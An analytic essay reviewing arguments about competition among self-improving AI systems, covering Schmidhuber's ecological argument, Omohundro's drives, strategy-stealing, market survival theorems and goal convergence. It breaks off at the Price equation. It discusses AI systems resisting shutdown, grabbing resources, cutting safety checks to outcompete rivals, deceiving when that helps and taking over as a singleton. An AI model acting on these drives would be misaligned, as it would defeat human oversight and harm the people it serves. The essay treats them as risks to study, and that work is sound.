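# Competition among self-improving AI systems: can one that changes itself only after a proof be outcompeted?

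## The argument from competition and the objection to it

A self-improving AI system, or self-improver, changes its own code, weights or design, or builds its successor, to do better by some measure. Much of the writing about such systems describes only one. But if one group can build a self-improver, other groups probably can too, and may give their systems different goals. The systems could then compete for the same chips, electricity and money.

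Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who in 2003 designed a theoretical self-improver called the Gödel machine, argues in *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012) that competition will decide which AIs dominate. The paper is a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Schmidhuber says that a Gödel machine preserves its values, because it rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by the goals it already has. A friendly one ought therefore to stay friendly, but he doesn't think this helps much. Attempts to make sure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", he writes, because once somebody posts a workable recipe that accepts any goal, many users will plug in many goals, some of them at odds with human ones. Physics and the supply of resources will then determine which goals help their AIs to multiply and dominate.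 He had used almost the same words the year before in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011), an interview for the forum LessWrong. There he also asks which values are "good", and answers that the survivors "will define this in hindsight".

In this argument, AI systems compete for physical resources much as species in one habitat do, and that competition determines which goals persist, so "ecological argument" is a fair name for it.

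### Goals, proofs and selection

In this literature, a goal usually means a utility function, which is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The agent tries to make the expected value of that number as high as it can. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use the stock example of an AGI (artificial general intelligence) whose utility equals the total number of paperclips in the universe. Offered a choice between 40 paperclips for certain and an even chance of 100 or none, it takes the gamble because that yields 50 on average. Under this definition, a goal doesn't have to make sense to a human.

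Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, distinguishes self-improvement in hardware, learning, code and the goal system. A change to the code or the learning process can also unintentionally shift what a system pursues. When such a shift happens over successive self-modifications, it is called goal drift.

A proof is a chain of steps from stated axioms to a conclusion. Each step follows a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. Testing a sorting routine on a million lists shows only that it worked on those lists, whereas a proof of correctness shows that it works on every list, provided that the axioms describe the programming language and the hardware accurately. In Schmidhuber's design, the axioms cover the machine's utility function, its hardware and all of its initial code. The machine may rewrite any of that code once it has proved that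 the rewrite is useful according to its utility function.

Selection can happen without anyone intending it. It occurs when things that copy themselves, or are copied by others, differ in ways their copies inherit, and some variants leave more copies than others. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) applies this to ordinary AI development: a new model inherits traits from the older model its developers fine-tuned, changes in data and training objectives create variation, and high benchmark scores attract usage and funding, which give a model more descendants. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that the pressure comes from the market, where firms that hand more of their work to AI would outcompete firms that still rely on people, much as a clothing company with industrial looms outcompetes one that uses manual ones.

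### What the argument assumes

Spelled out, the ecological argument needs five premises. Schmidhuber states the first four more or less openly and takes the last for granted.

1. The recipe for self-improvement spreads, so that many people can build a self-improver.
2. The people who use it give their systems different utility functions.
3. The resources that these systems need are scarce.
4. A system's utility function affects how fast it gains resources and multiplies.
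5. No single system wins outright before selection has had time to act.

The recipe has to be "practically feasible", as Schmidhuber himself puts it, and when he wrote it was not. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, his reply to the whole set of commentaries, was wary because the implementation of Gödel machines lagged so far behind the theory, and he wanted to see evidence that one strong enough to matter could exist within a century. That is a reason to doubt self-improvers that rely on proof. It does less damage to the ecological argument, which would work just as well with a recipe that involved no proofs at all. (Some LessWrong readers thought that whoever finds such a recipe should simply not post it, Wei Dai among them, in the comments on lukeprog's *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* (2012).)

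The recipe also requires the goal to be a separate component. *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes this as the assumption that an agent's planner is entirely separate from its utility function, so any planner can go with any goal. The post predicts that AGI will instead learn its utility function. In that case, users could not choose goals so exactly, but the goals would presumably still differ between systems, if only by accident, and that would be enough for selection to act on.

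The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that nearly any final goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence, which suggests that very capable systems could go on having different goals. Miller and colleagues accept that for nearly any such pairing, some environment permits it, but they deny that every environment does, and they give competition as a counterexample.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) suggests that competition for chips and energy has arguably already begun. A system that grows faster ends up with a larger share of the total even when there is plenty for everyone, but scarcity greatly affects whether the slower ones disappear.

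The argument depends mostly on the link between goals and growth, and assessing that link requires a definition of "multiply". *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) provides one by counting AI instances, each a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Instances earn revenue and attention, which they can use to gain further instances. An instance can put everything it earns into replication, or it can spend a fraction c on a service to humans, such as public health. Suppose that c is 5 per cent, that each generation replaces the last, and that humans give nothing in return. If two lines start out equal and only one provides the service, the other will be larger by a factor of 1/0.95 after one cycle and about 13 after fifty. In the paper's model, however, humans may repair instances that fail and reward them with data, hardware or capital, so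 an instance can recover resources it spends on such a goal.

Schmidhuber says least about the premise that nobody wins outright. If a single agent or coordinated body became too strong for any rival to compete with (a singleton), selection would end because there would be no competitors left. In the 2011 interview he said there was a high probability that, in the next few decades, a human-level AI could raise itself to massive superhuman intelligence within hours or days. A commenter, loup-vaillant, sensed a contradiction, since the first system to improve itself that fast could take over the world before it had any rivals. Another commenter, David Krueger, replied that this depends on how fast the improvement is, because the world is a big place.

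That seems right, but the speed of growth is still in dispute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is harder to get than recent economic models imply, because the time for each cycle of the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. But the paper also identifies growth that is faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, and a leading system growing that way could get far ahead of its competitors.

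### Two meanings of "compatible with the physical world"

One could summarize the argument by saying that only utility functions compatible with the physical world will last. "Compatible with the physical world" could mean either that pursuing the goal helps its holder keep and gain resources, or that the goal can be stated in physical terms at all.

Schmidhuber needs only the meaning about resources. Miller and colleagues take this argument furthest. In a universe so crowded that doing slightly worse than one's peers is fatal, they expect each AGI to gradually replace its original utility function with one better suited to survival, until the survivors all have nearly the same goals. Their mechanism differs slightly from Schmidhuber's. He expects systems whose goals put them at a disadvantage to lose ground to systems with other goals, whereas Miller and colleagues expect each system to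 give up such a goal to keep competing.

The worry about stating goals physically has a different origin, the physicist Max Tegmark's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Tegmark imagines an AI told to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It starts by promoting compassion and church attendance. Once it has a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness, it discovers that there are no souls, so its goal refers to nothing. Tegmark concludes that the only goals we can now program that are sure to stay well defined as an AI grows more intelligent are those stated in purely physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles. He also thinks that nobody has found such a goal that people would want.

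Even a goal stated in physical terms can become unclear when an agent's model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious what it should prefer. De Blanc proposes translating the agent's utility function from the old model to the new one. Suppose U assigns utilities to the states of the old model, O₀, and φ maps each state of the new model, O₁, to a probability distribution over old states. Then U∘φ, the average of U over that distribution, assigns utilities to the new states.

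He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions and then learns that there are five. A simple search for the best φ produced a mapping that gave utility 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to everything else, as one would hope. He calls the method ad hoc, and the computation is intractable for large models.

An agent can avoid the problem if its utility depends only on its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when its physics changes, but it then no longer has a goal about the world. A world-state utility can't avoid the problem this way, because it depends on the state of the physical world and not only on the agent's internal state or reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines utility on the agent's learned model of its environment, and acknowledges that any such definition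 rests on assumptions about that environment.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and says that a mathematically complete utility function is impossible to specify, because no physical computer could map and evaluate every possibility. This seems too strong to me as a general claim about rules, since a rule that values outcomes by counting paperclips applies even to cases that nobody has listed.

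 It works better against attempts to write down everything that humans value.

The two meanings of "compatible" are independent. A system that aims to minimise its own energy use has a goal that can be defined in physical terms, but it will not last long in competition. Conversely, the soul-saving system might be very good at raising money and buying data centres until it makes its discovery.

### The objection

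In the ecological argument, competition selects among self-improvers by their goals, but it would also select by how they decide which changes to make. A verified improver makes a change only after a formal proof that the change meets a stated condition. An unverified improver relies on tests, estimates or guesses. In *Self-improvement races*, Caspar Oesterheld (2016) argues that AIs willing to take risks can improve faster, because more changes probably work than provably work, but that they risk goal drift. A verified improver gives up growth by searching for proofs and by forgoing changes it cannot prove. If it gives up a lot, Gödel machines may disappear even though they keep their values reliably.

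Chalmers made a similar point about the "AI Nanny" suggested by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a system that would block further attempts to build greater-than-human AI until people understood the risks better. Chalmers replied that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, so by the time a nanny exists at level n, somebody will have an ordinary system at level n + 1. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents that evolve in competition face a related pressure to cut back on safety checks in order to outperform their peers.

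On the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Oesterheld compares the situation to an arms race. Each AI has a reason to gamble in order to win, but if they all gamble, they may get an outcome none of them wanted.

A result in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) seems to favour the verified improver. It concerns a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Here δₙ is the risk of accepting an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ is the gate's true positive rate, the share of good changes it accepts. The paper requires Σδₙ < ∞, which leaves a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change, and ΣTPRₙ = ∞, so that improvement never stops. Under these requirements, a gate that only classifies changes as safe or unsafe gains orders of magnitude less over any practical horizon than a verifier, whose gains grow linearly.

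However, the comparison applies only to a system that keeps its total risk bounded. An unverified improver can instead let the risk accumulate, and drifting will not put it at a competitive disadvantage unless the drift makes it worse at gathering resources.

Some systems improve themselves without proofs because their designers, or the systems themselves, decided not to wait for them. Others are accidental self-improvers, which nobody designed to improve themselves, so nobody asked for a proof. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that goal-seeking systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency, which is a reason to expect accidental self-improvers. Peter Salib (2026) argues the opposite in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*.

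Artificial life offers a loose parallel. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) cites a finding by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues that self-replication emerges spontaneously in random sets of instructions. This is weak evidence about systems that improve themselves by accident, because replication differs from improvement, but it does show that copying can start without anyone planning it.

The difference between deliberate and accidental cases affects what people can do about them. They can persuade or pay a deliberate gambler to wait for proofs, or use regulation to require it. With an accidental self-improver, there is no such decision to influence, and probably no formal statement of its goal from which a proof could start.

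### Goals, methods and whether there is a contest

Which goals win is a separate question from which method of improvement wins, and from whether there is a contest at all. If every self-improver used the same method, differences in their goals could determine which ones won, much as Schmidhuber describes. Systems that require proofs could still lose to systems with the same goal but other methods, and the winners might then gradually lose that goal. Neither result would follow if one system got far enough ahead of the rest.

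Miller and colleagues argue that the pressure of competition depends on the environment. An AGI that is by far the most powerful agent need not care how others treat it and can keep its utility function. One that faces a few strong rivals will probably make some changes, and the pressure becomes overwhelming only among many comparable AGIs that are struggling to survive. Competition affects a system that requires proof in much the same way. Without rivals, it can take as long as it likes over each proof, but among many near-equals it loses ground whenever it stops to search for one.

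## Which utility functions would survive competition

If self-improving systems differ only in their goals, whether some goals would drive out the others depends largely on whether a system must value resources for their own sake to be good at gathering them.

### Drives that almost any goal produces

Anything a system does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, points out that more of these resources would help with almost any goal. He therefore expects systems with very different goals to share four tendencies, which he calls drives, even if no programmer puts them in. The systems will use their resources more efficiently, protect themselves from anyone who might switch them off, acquire more resources, and look for new ways to raise their utility. For example, a chess program whose utility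 is the number of games it wins will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It may also try to get a spaceship to reach more resources.

A system can have an explicit goal that goes against a drive, but Omohundro says this has an economic cost. He considers counteracting the drive to acquire resources by giving AIs goals that limit resource use. A system with such a limit would stop growing while its competitors continued. So competition would probably displace the goals that are exceptions to his argument first.

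He makes a similar argument about how systems choose. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley can drive in circles forever, wasting time and energy. Omohundro calls this a vulnerability and relies on a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, adds that competitors have an incentive to find such flaws and take money from whoever has them. Markets and natural selection therefore push agents towards rationality, but only in situations that come up. He once watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, a behaviour that evolution had not corrected because the bird's ancestors never encountered bumpers. A self-improver can look for such flaws in itself before anyone exploits them.

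Bostrom later developed the argument into the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some subgoals, such as survival and self-improvement, are useful for nearly any final goal. This makes the ecological argument harder to make, because selection can only act on differences in behaviour. If a paperclip maximiser and a benevolent AI both gather resources as fast as they can, they will behave much the same for a long time.

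### Wanting resources and needing them

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), a reply to Chalmers, predicts that competition will favor programs whose goal is to acquire resources. It imagines a virtual society of programs that compete for limited computing resources. People could try out many different goals at first, but they would lose control once AGIs were building further AGIs. The resource-seeking programs would "naturally be more successful" at acquiring resources, and they would spread while the others perished, until nearly every program had that goal. The winners would be hostile only when it benefited them, much as countries have largely replaced war with economic competition because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. Hutter doesn't think abundance would prevent this, because the programs would quickly use up whatever there was. He allows that a powerful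 single world government, or a world with only one inhabitant, might prevent it.

The word "naturally" is the doubtful part of Hutter's argument. A program whose goal is to make paperclips also has a reason to acquire computing resources, so the argument requires it to be worse at acquiring them than a program whose goal is the resources themselves. How much worse it would be is an open question.

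The economist Robin Hanson studied an extreme version of this contest in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a model of how civilisations spread through space. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star system, and use its resources to launch seeds towards further oases. If nothing travels faster than light, the colonists at the frontier will eventually be the descendants of whoever spread fastest. Hanson argues that we can therefore predict how long they stay at each oasis and how many seeds they launch, even without knowing what the original colonists valued. They burn the commons because using enormous resources to go slightly faster helps them stay at the frontier.

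In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Shulman (2012) asks how much an ethical civilisation would lose in such a race. His Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while his Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can also expand at close to maximum speed if they carry instructions for creating these lives and wait to use them until they have reached the most distant galaxies available. A probe already needs an AI, astronomical data and vast technical knowledge, so Shulman estimates that the instructions would add perhaps one part in a billion to its data. Since engines, factories and shielding weigh far more than data storage, the probe might travel only a trillionth slower. When the Locusts had covered 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind.

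These numbers are guesses, but even if the penalty were a million times larger, the Eudaimonians would be only 10,000 light years behind after 10 billion light years.

The conclusion depends more on how far the race extends. If unclaimed resources stretched forever in every direction, any speed penalty would be too much, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. In our universe, expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends after some billions of light years. Shulman's conclusion also requires the instructions to survive copying, and he expects error-correcting codes to make mutation far rarer than in animals. He accepts that the Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed early on, as the Locusts do. But burning becomes less useful as the accessible universe fills up, and they would have no reason to burn the last oases.

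A commenter, apparently Hanson, agreed that this could work if the Eudaimonians were patient enough, but said it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. Another commenter worried that captured star systems might be hard to defend, in which case everyone would have to spend everything on weapons. This objection seems more serious, because the Eudaimonians can compete only by putting off spending on what they value, and they need to still have resources when they start.

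Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, generalises the point in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He argues that anyone who cares about the future, for whatever reason, has a reason to survive and gather resources, so evolution doesn't favour self-interest as such. If one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself, the first won't start by making people happy and let the rival expand unchecked.

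Animals evolved goals closely tied to their own survival and reproduction, but Christiano argues that machines would be different, for two reasons. First, animals don't plan backwards from distant outcomes, and multiply only because they have fairly immediate urges that lead to it. Second, their offspring are very lossy copies, so values don't pass reliably from one generation to the next. A machine that planned over long periods and copied itself exactly would have neither limitation, so selection would not favour one final goal over another. It would favour patience instead, and the most influential agents in a thousand years would be those that care today about what happens then.

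*Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to Christiano, is much less confident about how the future will turn out, because a vast number of unknown parameters will interact to produce it. That is a good reason to doubt Christiano's optimism, but it does little to weaken the narrower claim about selection. Selection could favor neither kindness nor paperclips, and the future could still go badly because most of the patient agents happened to want paperclips.

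### Where copying a rival's strategy fails

This line of thought is now usually called strategy-stealing, after an argument about certain symmetrical board games. The second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, and an extra move never hurts in these games. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies the idea to a contest between people and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those people wanted it to have. It assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would capture about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for.

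Christiano told Wei Dai in the comments that he meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument. It could be false in several ways.

Some agents care less about the distant future than their rivals do. Christiano thinks this gives the more patient agents a one-time advantage but doesn't change the basic dynamics. Dai called that "too glib", since a one-time advantage might be enough to cause the loss of much of what the universe could have contained. Christiano replied that he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future and might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

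Dai also pointed out that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. An AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues the user's real goals with superhuman planning, especially when unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that he meant the preferences people would have on reflection, including the preference to gain influence and stay in control of it.

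A similar difficulty affects any goal that covers how an agent behaves while it competes. The Eudaimonians could postpone happiness, but an AI that values never deceiving anyone can't postpone honesty until it has won. If deception helps to gather resources, such an AI is at a disadvantage throughout the competition. Selection would then work quite strongly against some final goals, and these are probably among the goals people would most like an AI to have.

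Copying can also fail when both sides can be ruined. Critics of the assumption built a small game to show this. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0. Player B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both players. If A passes, B gets the same choices, and if B passes too, each player wins with probability one half.

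Given the chance, B would press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 it expects from passing. A can predict this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing the button is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. So A surrenders, even though it had the same moves as B. The board-game argument fails here because it requires one side's gain to be the other's loss, and A would rather live in B's world than in no world at all. An agent that minds ruin less can therefore exploit one that minds it more.

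### What markets select for

Economists have formulated a more exact version of the question. They model a market in which traders with different utility functions compound their wealth, and ask which traders still have any after a very long time.

Take a bet at even odds that the bettor wins with probability 0.6. Someone who stakes a fraction f of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over many rounds they will win about 60 per cent of the time, so the logarithm of their wealth grows each round by an average of

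g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The table compares three stakes. The last column gives wealth after 100 rounds with exactly 60 wins, for a bettor who starts with 1.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth of expected wealth per round | Average log growth per round | Wealth after 60 wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | +0.020 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.002 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 20% | −∞ | 0 |

Staking everything gives by far the highest expected wealth, about 83 million times the starting amount after 100 rounds. But that average comes entirely from the roughly 6.5 × 10⁻²³ probability of winning every round, because a single loss leaves the bettor with nothing.

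An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth stakes 20 per cent of its wealth, because that stake maximises g. An agent whose utility is proportional to its wealth, such as the paperclip maximiser, stakes everything every time. In a long series of such bets it will almost certainly end up with nothing, even though each bet maximises its expected utility.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a general result of this kind in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). If all traders save the same share of their wealth, wealth gradually shifts towards whoever invests to maximise expected log growth. A trader with accurate beliefs but a different utility function can lose to a trader with mistaken beliefs, if the mistakes happen to bring the second trader's investments closer to those that maximise expected log growth.

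An agent that stakes everything on every bet can outgrow a cautious rival if its copies take separate bets. Suppose it splits its wealth among thousands of copies, each with a 60 per cent chance of doubling its share and a 40 per cent chance of losing it, and the winners split again. The copies' total wealth grows by about 20 per cent each round, and they are very unlikely to all die out. The greater danger to such an agent is a risk that hits all its copies at once, such as a war or a flawed self-modification that every copy installs.

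Later results give attitude to risk a much smaller role. They let traders choose how much to save, and they assume complete markets, in which a trader can buy a claim that pays out in any particular future circumstance. Alvaro Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), found that among equally patient traders the ones who predict accurately survive. Blume and Easley, in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), went on to show how patience and accuracy trade off. When the odds are the same in every period and the periods are independent, each trader has a survival index

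s = ln β − I.

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the weight it gives to utility one period later compared with utility now. I is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the trader's beliefs, which is zero when the beliefs are right and grows as they get worse. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, its consumption falls towards zero.

In a complete market with bounded total resources, the shape of a trader's utility function doesn't determine whether it survives. Two traders exchange claims until the ratio of their marginal utilities in each circumstance depends only on their starting positions, their discount factors and the probabilities they assign. If both have accurate beliefs but one is more patient, the ratio of the impatient trader's marginal utility to the patient trader's grows without limit over time. Because total resources are bounded, this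 can happen only if the impatient trader's consumption shrinks towards zero, which sends its marginal utility to infinity. Its attitude to risk affects how quickly this happens but can't prevent it.

In the same bet, a trader who thinks that the odds are fifty-fifty has I = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020. This mistake lowers the trader's index as much as discounting the future by an extra 2 per cent a round. A mistaken trader with β = 0.99 would outlast a well-informed one with β = 0.96, because their indices are about −0.030 and −0.041.

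This supports Christiano's claim about patience fairly well. The index has no term for what traders do with their wealth, so a trader who buys paperclips and one who funds hospitals do equally well if they are equally patient and accurate. But patience is itself a feature of a utility function, so selection would still be strong between an AI that optimizes for the next quarter and one that optimizes for the next million years, even if their other goals made no difference.

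The theorems depend on strong assumptions, though. Traders must value extra consumption more and more as their consumption approaches zero, which rules out the paperclip maximiser that stakes everything. Total resources must stay bounded, since attitudes to risk can again affect survival in an economy that keeps growing. Markets must also be complete, or a trader with accurate beliefs can disappear while a mistaken one survives.

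Above all, property must be secure. The traders in these models can't rob each other, and they keep their contracts. If strong agents could take what weak ones had saved, a patient agent that invested everything for the long run would be an attractive target, and wealth would tend to go to whoever was best at taking and holding it.

Omohundro expects self-improvers to want something like constitutional protection for property, to help them survive. He also suggests a defence that needs no law, which he calls energy encryption. A weak system scrambles its store of free energy in a way that only it can undo. If a stronger system conquers it, the weak system throws away the key and the energy becomes useless, so the stronger system does better by trading. But Omohundro says that people are only beginning to understand the balance between offence and defence among such systems. If offence has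 the advantage, the market theorems are little help in predicting who survives.

A system can also lose share without disappearing. Hanson, in *Hutter on Singularity*, doubts that a faster-growing way of life must quickly replace slower ones. Farmers soon displaced foragers from farmable land because land was what they needed most. Industry needed little land, and farming has survived through many of industry's doubling times. A commenter objected that if AIs doubled every year, they would outnumber humans by about 100,000 to one fifty years after the first AI, and the market would serve what the AIs wanted. Hanson's comparison is more reassuring for humans than for a slow self-improver, because humans and AIs may need partly different things, whereas two self-improvers that both need chips and electricity would compete for the same resources.

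### Goals that other agents can see

The strategy-stealing argument assumes that an agent with one goal can do whatever an agent with another goal can do. That may not hold if other agents can see its goal and treat it differently as a result. For example, an agent that cooperates only for its own gain can copy a loyal ally's behaviour, but it can't as easily pass as loyal to an agent that can read its code.

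Miller and colleagues expect an AGI to rewrite its utility function when it expects the change to serve its old goals better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its utility function. In one example, an AGI promises Alice a reward if she plays nice. Alice knows that the AGI will have no reason to give the reward once she has played nice, so she plays mean and both are worse off. If the AGI visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, Alice can trust it. Omohundro credits Shulman with a related exception to the rule that AIs protect their utility functions, in which an agent adds a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and shows this desire to others to deter them.

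It isn't clear which goals competition favours in general. When two agents must agree on how to split 100 dollars or else get nothing, it helps to have a utility function that finds anything below 80 dollars unbearable, but two agents with that utility function get nothing. Even honesty can be a disadvantage. Suppose an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers stay away if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and only raid the fields if they aren't sure. An AGI that can't lie will say so when its castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it loses the castle half the time. An AGI known to lie loses only its fields, because attackers can't tell from what it says whether the castle is strong.

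Miller and colleagues expect goals to converge under what they call hyper-competition, in which the universe is crowded and the AGIs all have the same technology and don't coordinate to reduce the competition. Each day every AGI meets another at random and plays a game in which the two can cooperate reliably only by showing suitable utility functions. An AGI devotes a share p of its utility function to influencing others and the remaining 1 − p to everything else it cares about. If a higher p brings in more resources, any AGI that doesn't raise its p will die, and p approaches one. Miller and colleagues compare the AGIs to firms in a perfectly competitive industry, which compete until no profit is left.

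This argument is informal and depends on severe conditions. Shulman's Eudaimonians do nearly as well as the Locusts because being a trillionth slower hardly matters, whereas under hyper-competition any slight handicap is fatal. Miller and colleagues also concede that different utility functions might be best in different places, such as near a black hole and in the space between galaxies. If the AGIs could coordinate, they might agree to keep p well below one, although each would be tempted to cheat in a way that only one neighbour could see.

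The argument also depends on what else could make promises credible. If a court could enforce the deal between Alice and the AGI, the AGI would not need to change what it values. The market theorems assume this kind of enforcement and imply that final goals hardly matter to survival. Miller and colleagues assume no such enforcement, and in their argument final goals nearly disappear. How strongly competition selects between final goals may therefore depend more on whether the competitors can make binding agreements than on physics, the factor Schmidhuber points to.

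A series of changes to a utility function can end in disaster even if the AI had good reasons for each one. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each agreeing to value both products equally. A powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks are worth it, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximiser now wants there to be no paperclips.

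The system could have protected itself by accepting only changes that also served its original goal, but allies have less reason to trust a partner whose new values come with that condition. A machine that required proof at each step might still have made both changes, because each one served the goals it had at the time. This casts some doubt on Schmidhuber's claim that a Gödel machine preserves its values.

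### Whether the survivors define what is good

Schmidhuber's remark that the survivors will define good values in hindsight could be just a prediction about how they will use the word "good". In that sense it is probably true, because agents that outlast their rivals will tend to approve of their own goals, if they judge goals at all.

Goals that survive competition are not necessarily good. David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued more specifically that Herbert Spencer treated "more evolved" as if it meant "better". Arguing from survival to goodness requires a further premise, that whatever persists is good, and bacteria make that premise hard to accept. Hutter notes that they are very good at surviving and replicating without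 being very intelligent, and they aren't obviously morally good either.

In Shulman's example, who wins depends on the size of the accessible universe. If the race is 10 billion light years long, the Eudaimonians lose almost nothing by being a trillionth slower, but if it never ends, they lose almost everything. If survivors defined what was good, we would get the strange result that identical happy lives are worth creating in a universe that expands as ours does but worthless in one that doesn't.

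The survivors might not agree with each other either. If competition selects mainly for patience and accurate beliefs, they could include a patient paperclip maximiser and a patient philanthropist, and it is hard to see which of them would do the defining. The kind of convergence Miller and colleagues describe would remove the disagreement, but it would require sacrifices that the survivors' earlier selves would have hated to make. Miller and colleagues compare hyper-competition to a famine in which relief goes to the 70 per cent of people who mutilate themselves the most. Nearly all the survivors injure themselves almost to death, and they would all have preferred a binding agreement to limit the harm.

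If there are no moral facts beyond what agents value, then no agent's standard is better than another's. One can defend Schmidhuber on these grounds, since nobody would have a better standard than the survivors, but people today could still judge a future full of Locusts by their own values. A commenter on Shulman's post offered a more modest defence, that our descendants will be much better placed than we are to know what they want. That may be right if they have had longer to think, but it gives no special authority to agents that are around only because they expanded faster.

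## Whether AI systems form a population that selection can act on

Competition can select between goals only if AI systems form a population that meets the conditions for natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin set these out in 1970, and the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, ask how well AI systems fit them. The conditions are:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
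2. Differential fitness: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Inheritance: parents and offspring tend to resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

These conditions don't require genes or individuals that copy themselves. Engineers often improve bus timetables by generating many variants and making new ones from the best, although, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* points out, a timetable can't replicate itself. AI systems could likewise meet the conditions while people do all the copying.

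### What counts as an individual, a copy and an offspring

AI systems are hard to count. A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and thousands of servers can run the same file at once. One could count each running instance as an individual, or each distinct file, or each line of models that a company sells under one name. The choice determines what reproduction means and who controls it.

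| Individual | How it multiplies | Where inherited differences come from | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Someone starts another instance of the same file | Nowhere, since the copies are identical | Usually the developer, in response to demand |
| Weight file | Someone copies it and fine-tunes the copy | New training data and objectives | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
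| Model line | A company trains a successor | New designs, data and methods | The company, under pressure from customers and rivals |
| Autonomous agent | It copies itself onto another machine | Changes it makes to the copy, if any | The agent |

*Self-Replicating Language Models* argues that a model which copies its own weight file replicates but can't evolve, because exact copies add no variation. That is right about a single line of copies, but selection could still act on a population that started with several different models. If one of them copied itself 10 per cent more often than the others, it would eventually make up nearly the whole population, even if no new variants appeared. This sorting is enough for the ecological argument, because Schmidhuber expects users to supply the variety of goals at the start.

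In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety uses a looser standard for what counts as offspring. Later systems only have to resemble earlier ones, so a model that a company trains from scratch still inherits something if it reuses old data or an old design. He gives the example of Microsoft replacing Internet Explorer with Edge, which it built on the technology behind Google's Chrome. Chrome's traits spread to a rival product this way without any browser reproducing.

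Hendrycks justifies the conditions with the Price equation, which gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

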